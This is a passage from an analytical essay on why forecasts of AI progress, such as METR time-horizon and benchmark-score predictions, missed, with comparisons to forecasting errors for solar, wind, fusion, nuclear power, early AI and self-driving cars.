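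The results differ among the forecasts that do state their inputs. Davidson's model had effective compute growing about 1.3 times as fast as spending on compute for training, but the actual ratio was about 4.8, according to Crox's figures. Each dollar therefore bought more than Davidson expected, so adjusting for unexpected spending does not remove most of his error. With *AI 2027*, compute grew about as predicted but progress was slower, so each dollar seems to have bought less than *AI 2027* predicted in 2025.

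Future forecasting contests could collect the missing information with two extra questions. Organisers would ask each participant to forecast the winning system's compute or cost as well as its score, and then to forecast the score again at ten times that cost. The two score forecasts would show how much the participant expects extra spending to improve the result, and organisers could rerun the forecast with the true cost once a developer disclosed it.

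## Causes of error other than growth

Asking forecasters to predict a second score at ten times the cost would show how much they expect extra spending to improve the result, but it would not catch every mistake. A forecaster who knows next year's budgets exactly can still extend the wrong trend, misread the scores, or use no trend at all.

### Choosing a trend

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, so the forecast depended on how fast that figure would double. Past data supported several answers:

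| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Implied time horizon, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra reviewed her forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She had started from the rule of thumb and gone a little higher in case growth had sped up, but she mostly ignored the 2025 rate. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, was about 12 hours. A steady path from five hours to 24 would have reached 12 hours in late July.

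Every row of the table assumes exponential growth, and none uses figures for budgets or staff. The gap between 16 and 54 hours comes entirely from the choice of years. Cotra also extrapolated from the beginning of January instead of from 24 November, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Correcting that raises the 16 hours to about 19 and the 54 to about 68, so the start date matters much less than the choice of trend.

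Todd made a similar mistake. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often forecast values halfway between the fast and slow trends. AI progress continued on the fast trend.

Cotra now thinks she should have relied on the previous year alone. That rule would have worked for 2026, but one year of data covers only a few models, and a forecaster who always follows the latest trend will sometimes extend a temporary burst. The year before, Cotra had overestimated 2025 scores on nearly every benchmark in the AI Digest survey.

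### How much the measurement moved

The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, which would mean no improvement on Opus 4.5, to 66 hours, which is above every figure in the table. METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once in six attempts and four in all six. From May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

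Changing the tasks can also change the trend. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228. The new set lowered the estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In a year, an estimate of five hours would grow to 23 hours at the old rate and 35 at the new one, even though both trends are based on mostly the same AI systems.

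The human completion times are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only five of its 31 longest tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could still make the time horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, so the faster trend is more certain than any single time horizon.

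By November METR was using a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the longest time horizon would be about 35 hours at the end of December, above Cotra's median but inside her range. In March she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours, which now looks too high. However, she was predicting performance on tasks like the old ones, and 27 hours on the new tasks may not represent the same ability as 27 hours on those.

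Time horizons may also stop reflecting difficulty as tasks get longer. Cotra points out that an hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, whereas a team can split a month-long project into parts. If an AI system can do each part and keep good records, its measured time horizon could rise sharply after only a modest gain in ability. A forecaster who predicted that gain correctly would still underestimate the time horizon.

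### Whether inputs made the trend faster

The article *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It links the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The article predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. If the faster trend was caused by inputs speeding up, extending the slower trend would be a form of the mistake that the growth explanation describes.

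That account depends more on how companies divided their compute than on how much they had. Suppose a company's training compute grows fourfold in a year, as before, while the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold. A forecaster who knew only the company's total compute would have no warning of this increase.

Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump on three measures of capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress did not speed up on a fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Companies had increased their inputs in general, so a speed-up caused by inputs alone should have appeared on all four measures. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions.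 The comparison is weak evidence that a change of method caused the speed-up, because WeirdML has only a year of results from before reasoning models.

Inputs may still have contributed, since reasoning models use more compute for each answer. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, attributed more than two-thirds of their improvement to longer thinking time. He said that in some cases an AI agent cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer. Figures for training compute exclude this spending. But the share is disputed, and a later 80,000 Hours episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, has a chapter called "Inference scaling wasn't as big as believed" (inference means running a trained model).

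Other inputs may have mattered in 2026. Todd suggested that one jump early in the year might reflect an unusually large rise in training compute that a company could not sustain. AI's help with research, which METR found at Anthropic, also sped up progress. Neither can explain why the trend accelerated in 2024.

The faster trend was visible before Cotra made her forecast, whatever its cause. She could have used the 2025 doubling time without having an opinion about inputs, so most of the gap between her 24 hours and the 54 hours comes from misjudging the past, as with algorithmic progress in Bio Anchors.

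### New methods

A trend doesn't help a forecaster if a new method breaks it. Minerva, which Google made by training an existing language model further on mathematical text, produced a jump in MATH scores in 2022. The reasoning model o3 produced a similar jump on FrontierMath in December 2024, about a week after Cotra registered her forecast for the end of 2025.

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, used several past examples to support the argument that forecasters anchor on what AI can already do. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that what computers could do would depend on programmers' ability to write explicit rules for every situation, but deep learning soon proved them wrong. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a cheap way of making predictions, which fitted the systems of the time but not the text and image generators that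 followed. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do omitted programming, mathematics and answering questions.

Erdil thinks trends work fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For the rest, he would start from the human brain, which shows that a certain amount of computation and experience is enough to do them. He assumed that the compute needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's could lie anywhere between what people had already used and 10⁴⁵ operations, with every order of magnitude equally likely. A thousandfold growth in total use by 2030 would then give about a 20% chance of success, which he halved in case the model was wrong. But Bio Anchors also started from the brain, and its date now looks too late. Starting from the brain avoids relying on what present systems can do, but it leaves enormous uncertainty about how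 much compute is enough.

Rare breakthroughs alone would not make most forecasts too low. Suppose a benchmark usually rises five points a year, but each year has a one-in-four chance of bringing a new method that adds another 40. A forecaster who knows these odds will still give a median forecast of five points, which will be right three years out of four. In the fourth year it will be 40 points too low, making the average error 10 points. Generalist forecasters were too low on most benchmarks, so either new methods arrived more often than they expected or the same few methods improved many benchmarks at once.

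New methods can also make people expect too much. Wiblin recalled that after the first reasoning models, many people in AI hoped that skills learned on checkable problems such as mathematics would carry over to messier tasks such as booking a flight. This mostly did not happen during 2025. Over that year, Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for strong artificial general intelligence from July 2031 to November 2033.

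To separate the effect of a new method from that of growth, researchers would have to test the new method with the old amount of compute and the old method with the new amount. If the new method works only on very large models, the improvement depends on both causes, and assigning a single percentage to either is misleading. Minerva may be such a case, because Google built it on a model that had used far more training compute than GPT-3. Growth also has a slower effect, since a field with more researchers should discover more methods. It could therefore make breakthroughs more frequent over a decade while explaining very little about when any one of them occurs.

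### What a few percentage points mean

Todd said his forecasts were also low because he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had treated the first more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

Odds make the difference clearer. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction.

| Change in score | Change in odds | Odds multiplied by |
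|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.020 to 0.042 | 2.0 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.11 to 0.25 | 2.3 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.11 to 0.14 | 1.2 |

Epoch AI uses this scale to combine mathematics benchmarks. In its model, the chance that an AI system solves a problem depends on the system's ability minus the problem's difficulty, and equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. If ability improves steadily, scores therefore follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly from zero, then quickly through the middle, and levelling off near the top. Someone who sees only the slow early part will expect slow progress to continue.

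FrontierMath scores show how much the choice of scale can affect a forecast. The best score rose from 2% to about 41% during 2025. Adding the same number of percentage points each month gives about 70% by the end of September 2026. Multiplying the odds by the same factor each month gives about 90%, closer to the actual score of 94%. However, if the trend starts from the 24% that o3 reached in December 2024, the two methods give 53% and 55%, both far too low.

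The choice of scale explains less of the 2021 forecast error on MATH. Hypermind's forecasters expected accuracy to rise from about 7% to 12.7%, which was 13% of the actual rise in percentage points. On the more suitable log-odds scale, they still expected only 25% of the actual rise.

If forecasters misread scores, their forecasts should be too low for benchmarks with scores near zero and too high for those near the top, whereas unexpected inputs should push scores above forecasts at every level. The AI Digest survey contains one high-scoring benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and the forecast for it was too high. But according to Epoch AI, some respondents had the S-curve in mind and thought the benchmark was on the steep part and would soon approach its ceiling. Together, the models Epoch AI had tested had solved 87% of the problems, though no single model had solved that many. Knowing the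 shape of the curve therefore helps forecasters only a little if they don't know how close scores are to the ceiling.

### Guessing exponential growth by eye

Some quantities, such as revenue and time horizons, are not capped at 100%, and people extrapolate them poorly even when they can see all the data. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the last. Five steps later, the series reaches about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants gave less than half the correct value.

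In the model Wagenaar and Timmers give in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people understand that a series keeps multiplying but use far too small a multiplier. If the series grows by a factor of eᵇ at each step, people continue it with a factor of about α × e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, someone who sees the series above will multiply by 1.22 each time instead of 2.72, and arrive at about 400 after five steps.

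In 1978 Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students the same growth curves as three, five or seven numbers, with 20 seconds for each problem. Seeing more numbers made the students' guesses worse. Those who saw three numbers gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven. Wagenaar and Timmers suggest that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same curve is shown as more numbers. They also found that showing a few widely spaced numbers mainly made students more willing to give a large answer, without making them more sensitive to the rate of growth.

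Error also depends on how information is presented. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated the spread of a disease. Some learned that cases were growing 26% a day and others that they were doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate.

| Information given | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
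| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

Faster growth led to larger errors, and presenting growth as doubling times reduced them. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reported that people judged falling series much better than rising ones. Forecasters might therefore do better if organisers asked how far the compute needed for a fixed score will fall, instead of how far performance will rise.

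Charts with a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal multiples, have mixed results. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people who saw epidemic data on ordinary charts guessed far too low, while those who saw it on logarithmic charts came closer. But in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, participants overestimated growth on a logarithmic chart, and many misread its scale marks.

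These experiments provide little evidence about forecasters who calculate growth rather than judge a curve by eye. Cotra worked from a doubling time, and her error came from which one she chose. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey likewise multiplied revenue by a growth factor, but chose one that was too small. The bias probably matters more for members of the public, and for experts who answer dozens of survey questions quickly.

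Poor intuition about exponentials and unexpected growth in inputs both produce larger errors for more distant dates, so they are easy to confuse. A properly fitted exponential curve helps to separate them. In the earlier example of a performance index, the bias could explain the 15 points between the straight-line and exponential forecasts, but not the 107 points by which the outcome exceeded the exponential forecast once effort grew faster.

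### Forecasts without a trend

Many forecasters don't extrapolate from a trend at all. The AI Digest respondents' largest miss on a benchmark was on Cybench, the set of cybersecurity contests, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations for their forecasts and found that some had not extrapolated from existing scores and said only that the benchmark seemed hard. AI researchers seem to have reasoned similarly about the milestones in the 2022 survey.

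Other respondents doubted that companies would publish high scores. They thought companies would avoid the attention, since a model that wins hacking contests might help real attackers. Someone could make this mistake about disclosure even while predicting the technology perfectly.

Respondents whose predictions were close to the result on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, tended to rely more on past rates of improvement. They predicted scores between 0.9 and 1.2, and the result was 1.13. Those who predicted less than 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called the number a naive guess. Some predicted more than 1.82, which the survey's notes implied was the highest possible score. If unexpected growth in inputs had been the main problem, the people who extended past rates should also have been wrong. However, the sample is small, and respondents who extended trends did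 not all use the same data.

### Which benchmarks people look at

The record may exaggerate how far forecasts lag behind progress, because companies can work directly on a benchmark once researchers publish it. Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on it. If a company moves 50 engineers onto one benchmark, its total research effort stays the same, but scores on that benchmark will probably rise faster than the technology as a whole improves. Epoch AI found that progress sped up mostly in programming and mathematics, where companies had concentrated their work and computers can check the answers.

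Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are designed to be self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR says AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such measurements with OpenAI's data on its own use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete there at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. A forecast of slow progress in useful work might therefore have been more accurate than benchmark scores suggest. But the comparison covers only a few months at one company, whose staff can choose harder work for AI as it improves.

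Selective attention adds a second distortion, because people discuss the benchmarks that surprised them. Suppose forecasters predict scores on 40 benchmarks without any bias, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. If commentators write only about the ten scores that most exceeded the forecasts, the forecasts for those ten will be about 19 points too low on average. A reader would see a large systematic error even though the full set of forecasts was unbiased.

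Choosing forecasts after their outcomes are known could affect lists such as Todd's review of his own and other people's forecasts. It cannot explain the misses in contests whose organisers fixed the questions in advance, including the one on MATH in 2021. Companies can still work on the benchmarks used in those contests, however. Organisers could check for that by writing two sets of problems of equal difficulty, publishing one and keeping the other secret. If scores rose faster on the published set, the difference would show how much of the surprise came from work aimed at the benchmark.

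## Growth and forecast error in other technologies

Forecasts for fast-growing technologies have been wrong in both directions. Forecasts of solar power were too pessimistic for years while the industry grew very fast, which seems to support the growth explanation. Solar panel prices also avoid a problem with AI benchmarks, which is that companies can train for a published benchmark and may make progress look faster than it is. But forecasts for nuclear power, early AI and self-driving cars were too optimistic, even though those fields also grew fast.

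### Solar power

Researchers who advise on climate policy use large computer models of energy and the economy to estimate the cost of cutting emissions. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall in costs averaged 2.6% a year and never reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate compounds to a 23% fall and the actual rate to an 80% fall.

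The modellers deliberately built in some of this pessimism. In such a model, cheap panels lead to more installations, which make panels cheaper still, so a model without limits may show panels being installed faster than anyone could build them. Modellers therefore capped the speed of installation and set a floor below which costs could never fall. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence for them. They also note that modellers call their numbers projections, to signal that they are not meant as forecasts, but the same models inform global climate policy.

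The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, made a similar mistake about installations. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, its scenarios kept annual solar installations roughly flat at their latest level. Each year the agency raised the starting point to match the new figures and then drew another flat line, which is a form of calendar-time extrapolation. In one scenario, the world added 144 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity a year through 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*. In 2025 the world added more than 600 GW of solar alone, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*.

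The agency did much better on quantities that change slowly. A review of its annual outlooks from 1993 to 2022, described by pv magazine, found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar were far too low. This difference within one organisation's forecasts is consistent with the growth explanation.

Short-term forecasts had smaller errors. The research company BloombergNEF publishes forecasts early each year. According to pv magazine, these have been about 10% below actual installations on average since 2011.

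The IEA still expects annual solar additions to grow little. In its 2025 outlook, it forecasts an average of 540 to 650 GW a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. This time the flat forecast may be right. In October 2025 the agency lowered its forecast for the rest of the decade, citing slowdowns in China and the United States, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

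Wind power costs also fell much faster than experts surveyed in 2015 expected. By 2019–20, they were below the level to which the experts had given only a 10% chance, according to Berkeley Lab. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that when the survey was repeated in 2020, the experts forecast costs for 2050 that were 50% lower than those predicted in 2015.

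Some experts may have expected steeper falls than they were willing to predict. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar has already had one. A forecaster who holds back for this reason would predict the falls too late even if they knew exactly how much the industry would grow.

### Experts against statistical models

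If experts are too cautious, a formula fitted to past costs might do better. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested this on six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser, which use electricity to make hydrogen. They compared actual costs in 2019 with two sets of forecasts: probability ranges that experts had given in structured surveys, and forecasts from four statistical models using only data from before the forecast date.

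The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But these forecasts were also too high for five of the six. Costs had fallen faster than either the experts or the past trend suggested, as study co-author Elena Verdolini explained in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

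Six technologies are a small sample. By chance alone, at least five of six would miss on the same side about 22% of the time. The technologies are also related, and the comparison covers a single decade, when many governments were promoting clean energy. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* suggests that the cause was a change in the whole sector, driven by new policies and by social and market forces. If so, the misses shared one unexpected cause, and part of it was faster growth in demand.

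Experts have done poorly when asked directly for future costs, but they may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit has to be customised. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

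Forecasters can also be too hopeful about clean energy, as participants in the 2022 tournament were about hydrogen and carbon capture.

### Simple trends on many technologies

The best evidence on trend forecasts comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), *How predictable is technological progress?*. They used cost records for 53 technologies, many outside energy, including transistors, DNA sequencing, plastics, televisions and milk. They repeatedly chose a past year and forecast later costs using only the six most recent years of data available at that point. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead.

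Their rule is very simple. They take the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the last five changes and assume that it will continue. A technology whose cost has fallen by 10% a year keeps falling by 10% a year. Random shocks push the cost off this path, and their effects last. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past changes used and τ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is roughly

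K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ reflects new shocks adding up, and τ²/m reflects error in the estimated slope. For solar modules, K is about 0.15, so a typical ten-year forecast would be wrong by a factor of about 2.3 if based on five past changes and about 1.7 if based on 33. The actual squared errors across the 53 technologies were about twice what this formula gives, because unusually good or bad years tend to follow one another. A forecast of one technology can therefore be wrong by a factor of two even if the method is unbiased.

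Farmer and Lafond found little bias in the errors. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, they could not reject the hypothesis that progress was equally likely to be faster or slower than predicted. For longer forecasts, progress was slightly slower than predicted, but fewer technologies had records long enough to test this.

This result may overstate the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop. Costs for some of those 13 may have fallen for a few years and then stopped falling, in which case a fitted trend would have predicted costs that were too low. The 6,391 forecasts also overlap heavily, so the number of independent tests is much smaller.

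Even so, there is no sign that technologies in general improve faster than their past trends predict, as they would if growth in research kept speeding up unnoticed. When experts are too pessimistic about a technology that has stayed on its trend, the error is in their judgement, and they could have avoided it by extending the trend in a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

Solar is mostly a case of this kind. The price of modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Someone who extended that rate from 2010 would have predicted a 65% fall by 2020, much closer to the actual 80% than the modellers' average forecast of 23%. The comparison is loose because the modellers were projecting the cost of whole systems, not just modules. But a forecaster could have done much better without foreseeing how fast the industry would grow.

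### Forecasting from production instead of time

Farmer and Lafond's rule is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (everything the industry has ever made) doubles. For solar modules, each doubling has cut the price by about 23%.

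Wright's law is a rough kind of effort-based extrapolation. Making panels does not itself make them cheaper, but Way and colleagues point out that production tends to rise with the research and other efforts that do, and is easier to measure.

The two laws give the same forecast as long as cumulative production grows at a constant rate. Let cost fall as cumulative production rises, with exponent ω:

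cost = starting cost × (cumulative production / starting cumulative production)^(−ω)

If cumulative production grows at a continuous rate r, then after t years it has risen by a factor of e^(rt), and

cost = starting cost × e^(−ωrt)

This is Moore's law with a yearly rate of ω × r. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated ω at 0.380 and r at 0.318 for solar modules. The product of the two, 0.121, matches the actual yearly rate of price decline.

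The laws give different forecasts when growth in production changes. The table applies the solar figures to the next ten years:

| Production over the next ten years | Cost left under Moore's law | Cost left under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at this year's level | 30% | 55% |
| Keeps growing as before | 30% | 30% |
| Cumulative production grows twice as fast | 30% | 9% |

The difference takes time to appear. If solar production has grown by about 37% a year and then stops growing, cumulative production still rises by 27% in the first year. Swings in production change the cumulative total even less in slow-growing industries, where one year's output is a small part of it. This is also why time alone predicted chip density well while the industry steadily added researchers.

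### Knowing future production helps only a little

Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on 51 technologies, using the same method of forecasting from past years. Wright's law requires future production as an input, so in each of thousands of forecasts they used the amounts that the industries went on to produce. If unexpected growth were the main reason trend forecasts fail, Wright's law should have been much more accurate.

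It did only slightly better. Its advantage was clearest for the most distant dates, where there were few forecasts to compare. The two laws also tended to miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so most of the error must have come from something other than misjudged production.

However, production in these industries mostly grew smoothly, so forecasts had little unexpected growth to correct for. Lafond and colleagues show that Wright's law should have its largest advantage where growth has varied a lot, partly because varied growth makes ω easier to estimate. Many of the records are for chemicals and come from a book published in 1972. An industry that suddenly multiplied its spending, as AI developers did, might give a different result. An earlier study by Alberth found Wright's law far superior.

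Growth in production is also a poor guide to how fast a technology improves. Cumulative production of wind turbines in the data grew by about 43% a year, faster than that of solar modules, but the cost of turbines fell by less than 4% a year, compared with 11% for solar modules.

Wright's law allows a rough estimate of how much growth contributed to the forecast error for solar. With flat yearly installations, which the IEA's scenarios assumed, the law predicts a 45% fall in cost over ten years, compared with 70% if production keeps growing. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between these predictions is about 45% of the gap between the modellers' average projection and the outcome. The rest of the gap arose because modellers projected a smaller fall than the law predicts for flat installations, and because costs fell faster than it predicts for growing production.

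The true share is probably below 45%. Many modellers allowed for some growth. Part of the growth also resulted from falling costs, because cheaper panels attract buyers. The estimate also applies figures for modules to whole systems, and Lafond and colleagues derived those figures partly from data from after 2010.

### Fusion and the money that never came

Forecasts can also fail because inputs grow less than expected. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) planned how to build a demonstration power plant that would run on nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) did not give a single date. Its planners wrote that others would decide the funding, so they described five levels of effort:

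| Level of effort | Demonstration plant operates | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research at an arbitrary level | perhaps never | – |
| Moderately expanding | early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The slower "moderately expanding" programme would have cost more in total than the "aggressive" one, partly because it would have paid for staff and operations for more years.

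US fusion funding grew rapidly in the 1970s, and in 1980 Congress passed an act that called for a demonstration plant around 2000. But the energy crisis was ending, and the government never carried out the act, according to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004). Stephen Dean had chaired the committee that prepared the 1976 plan. The plan's "aggressive" path required $835 million for 1987, but the administration requested $333 million, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000). For 1990 the path required $746 million and the budget was $318 million. Adjusted for inflation, the shortfalls were larger, because only the planned amounts are in 1978 dollars.

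At $318 million a year, spending the $15.5 billion would take 49 years, even without inflation. A programme planned to finish in 1998 would then run until about 2027. Even that date may be too early, since ERDA's planners thought a programme funded at too low a level might never produce a plant.

The pattern repeated after 1990, when a government panel recommended 2025 as the target date for a demonstration plant, provided that the budget rose to $620 million by 1996. Congress instead cut the 1996 budget to $244 million, and no demonstration plant had been built by the end of 2025.

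The plan failed if it is read as a promise of fusion power in 1998. It can also be read as a set of conditional forecasts, which were never tested because no government paid for the faster paths. People who expected funding to keep rising predicted dates that were too early.

Lack of money may not be the only reason. In 1979, congressional auditors warned in GAO's *Fusion* that formidable physics and engineering problems remained and that others might still be undiscovered. The planners did allow for technical trouble. On the "aggressive" path, postponing one major decision from 1979 to 1983 would have delayed the plant from 1998 to 2004. By their figures, funding therefore mattered more than physics, but they were also the people requesting the funding.

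Laser fusion is a useful comparison because the Department of Energy's defence programmes paid for its large new machines. Dean reported in 2004 that the National Ignition Facility in California aimed to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. It succeeded in December 2022, about 12 years late, even though its machine had been funded and built. More money would therefore probably not have kept the 1976 plan fully on schedule.

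### Nuclear power and early AI

Forecasts for some other technologies were too optimistic even while the field was growing fast. Nuclear power spread about as quickly in the 1970s as solar and wind have in recent decades, according to Way and colleagues, but it became more expensive. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

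In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced early predictions about AI to their original sources and found that optimism peaked between 1956, when the field began, and about 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 30 years after that deadline.

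The mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly changed his forecasts for machine intelligence. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over scientific research in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970.

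Some of the most famous predictions are less clear than they seem. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that require flexibility in rough surroundings. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found several obvious errors in the article.

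The people whose predictions about AI became famous were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

Muehlhauser did not measure how fast the field grew. It must have grown quickly in percentage terms, since it started in 1956 with a handful of people, and one researcher recalled "explosive growth" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory in 1974.

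Funding cuts may explain some of the missed dates, as with fusion, but the best-known cuts came around 1973, after Simon's deadline for chess had passed in 1967. Some cuts were also a response to disappointing results. The US government stopped funding machine translation after an official report found in 1966 that computers still could not translate general scientific text. Historians also disagree about the later period. Nils Nilsson, one of the historians Muehlhauser cites, describes 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

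A better explanation is that the pioneers badly underestimated the work required. Many believed that a machine that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought, and that they would soon learn how people think.

The earlier formula for a fixed amount of work shows how this mistake can outweigh growth. Suppose forecasters believe a goal needs ten years of work at today's effort, and they ignore the fact that effort is growing at a continuous 20% a year:

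| Work actually needed, in years at today's effort | Years until the goal | Forecast of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | too late |
| 32 | 10 | right |
| 1,000 | 26.5 | too early |

All three forecasters overlook the same growth, but whether a forecast is too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on how much the forecaster misjudges the size of the task. The two errors cancel out when the task is about three times as large as the forecaster thinks.

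### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars attracted far more money than early AI. General Motors bought the start-up Cruise in 2016, and Ford committed $1 billion to another, Argo AI, in 2017. Forecasts were bold. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford announced it would have a fully autonomous car in commercial ride services by 2021.

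Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, three years after Brin's deadline and only in part of the Phoenix area. Ford never launched its service. Argo closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

Optimism about self-driving cars probably helped to cause the field's growth. Investors funded the technology because they expected it soon, so the same belief produced both the rising budgets and the early predicted dates. A company that is raising money or selling cars also has a reason to announce an early date. Solar, by contrast, grew because customers, often with subsidies, were buying a product that already worked. The IEA had nothing to sell, and its reputation could suffer if it sounded too enthusiastic.

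### Growth against error

The table sorts the main cases by how fast effort or production was growing and by the direction of the error.

| Growth | Forecasts too late (progress faster than predicted) | Forecasts too early (progress slower than predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI since 2021 (most generalist forecasts); solar power; wind power | AI from 1956 to about 1973; self-driving cars; US nuclear power in the 1970s |
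| Slow or shrinking | no clear case | US magnetic fusion after 1980 |

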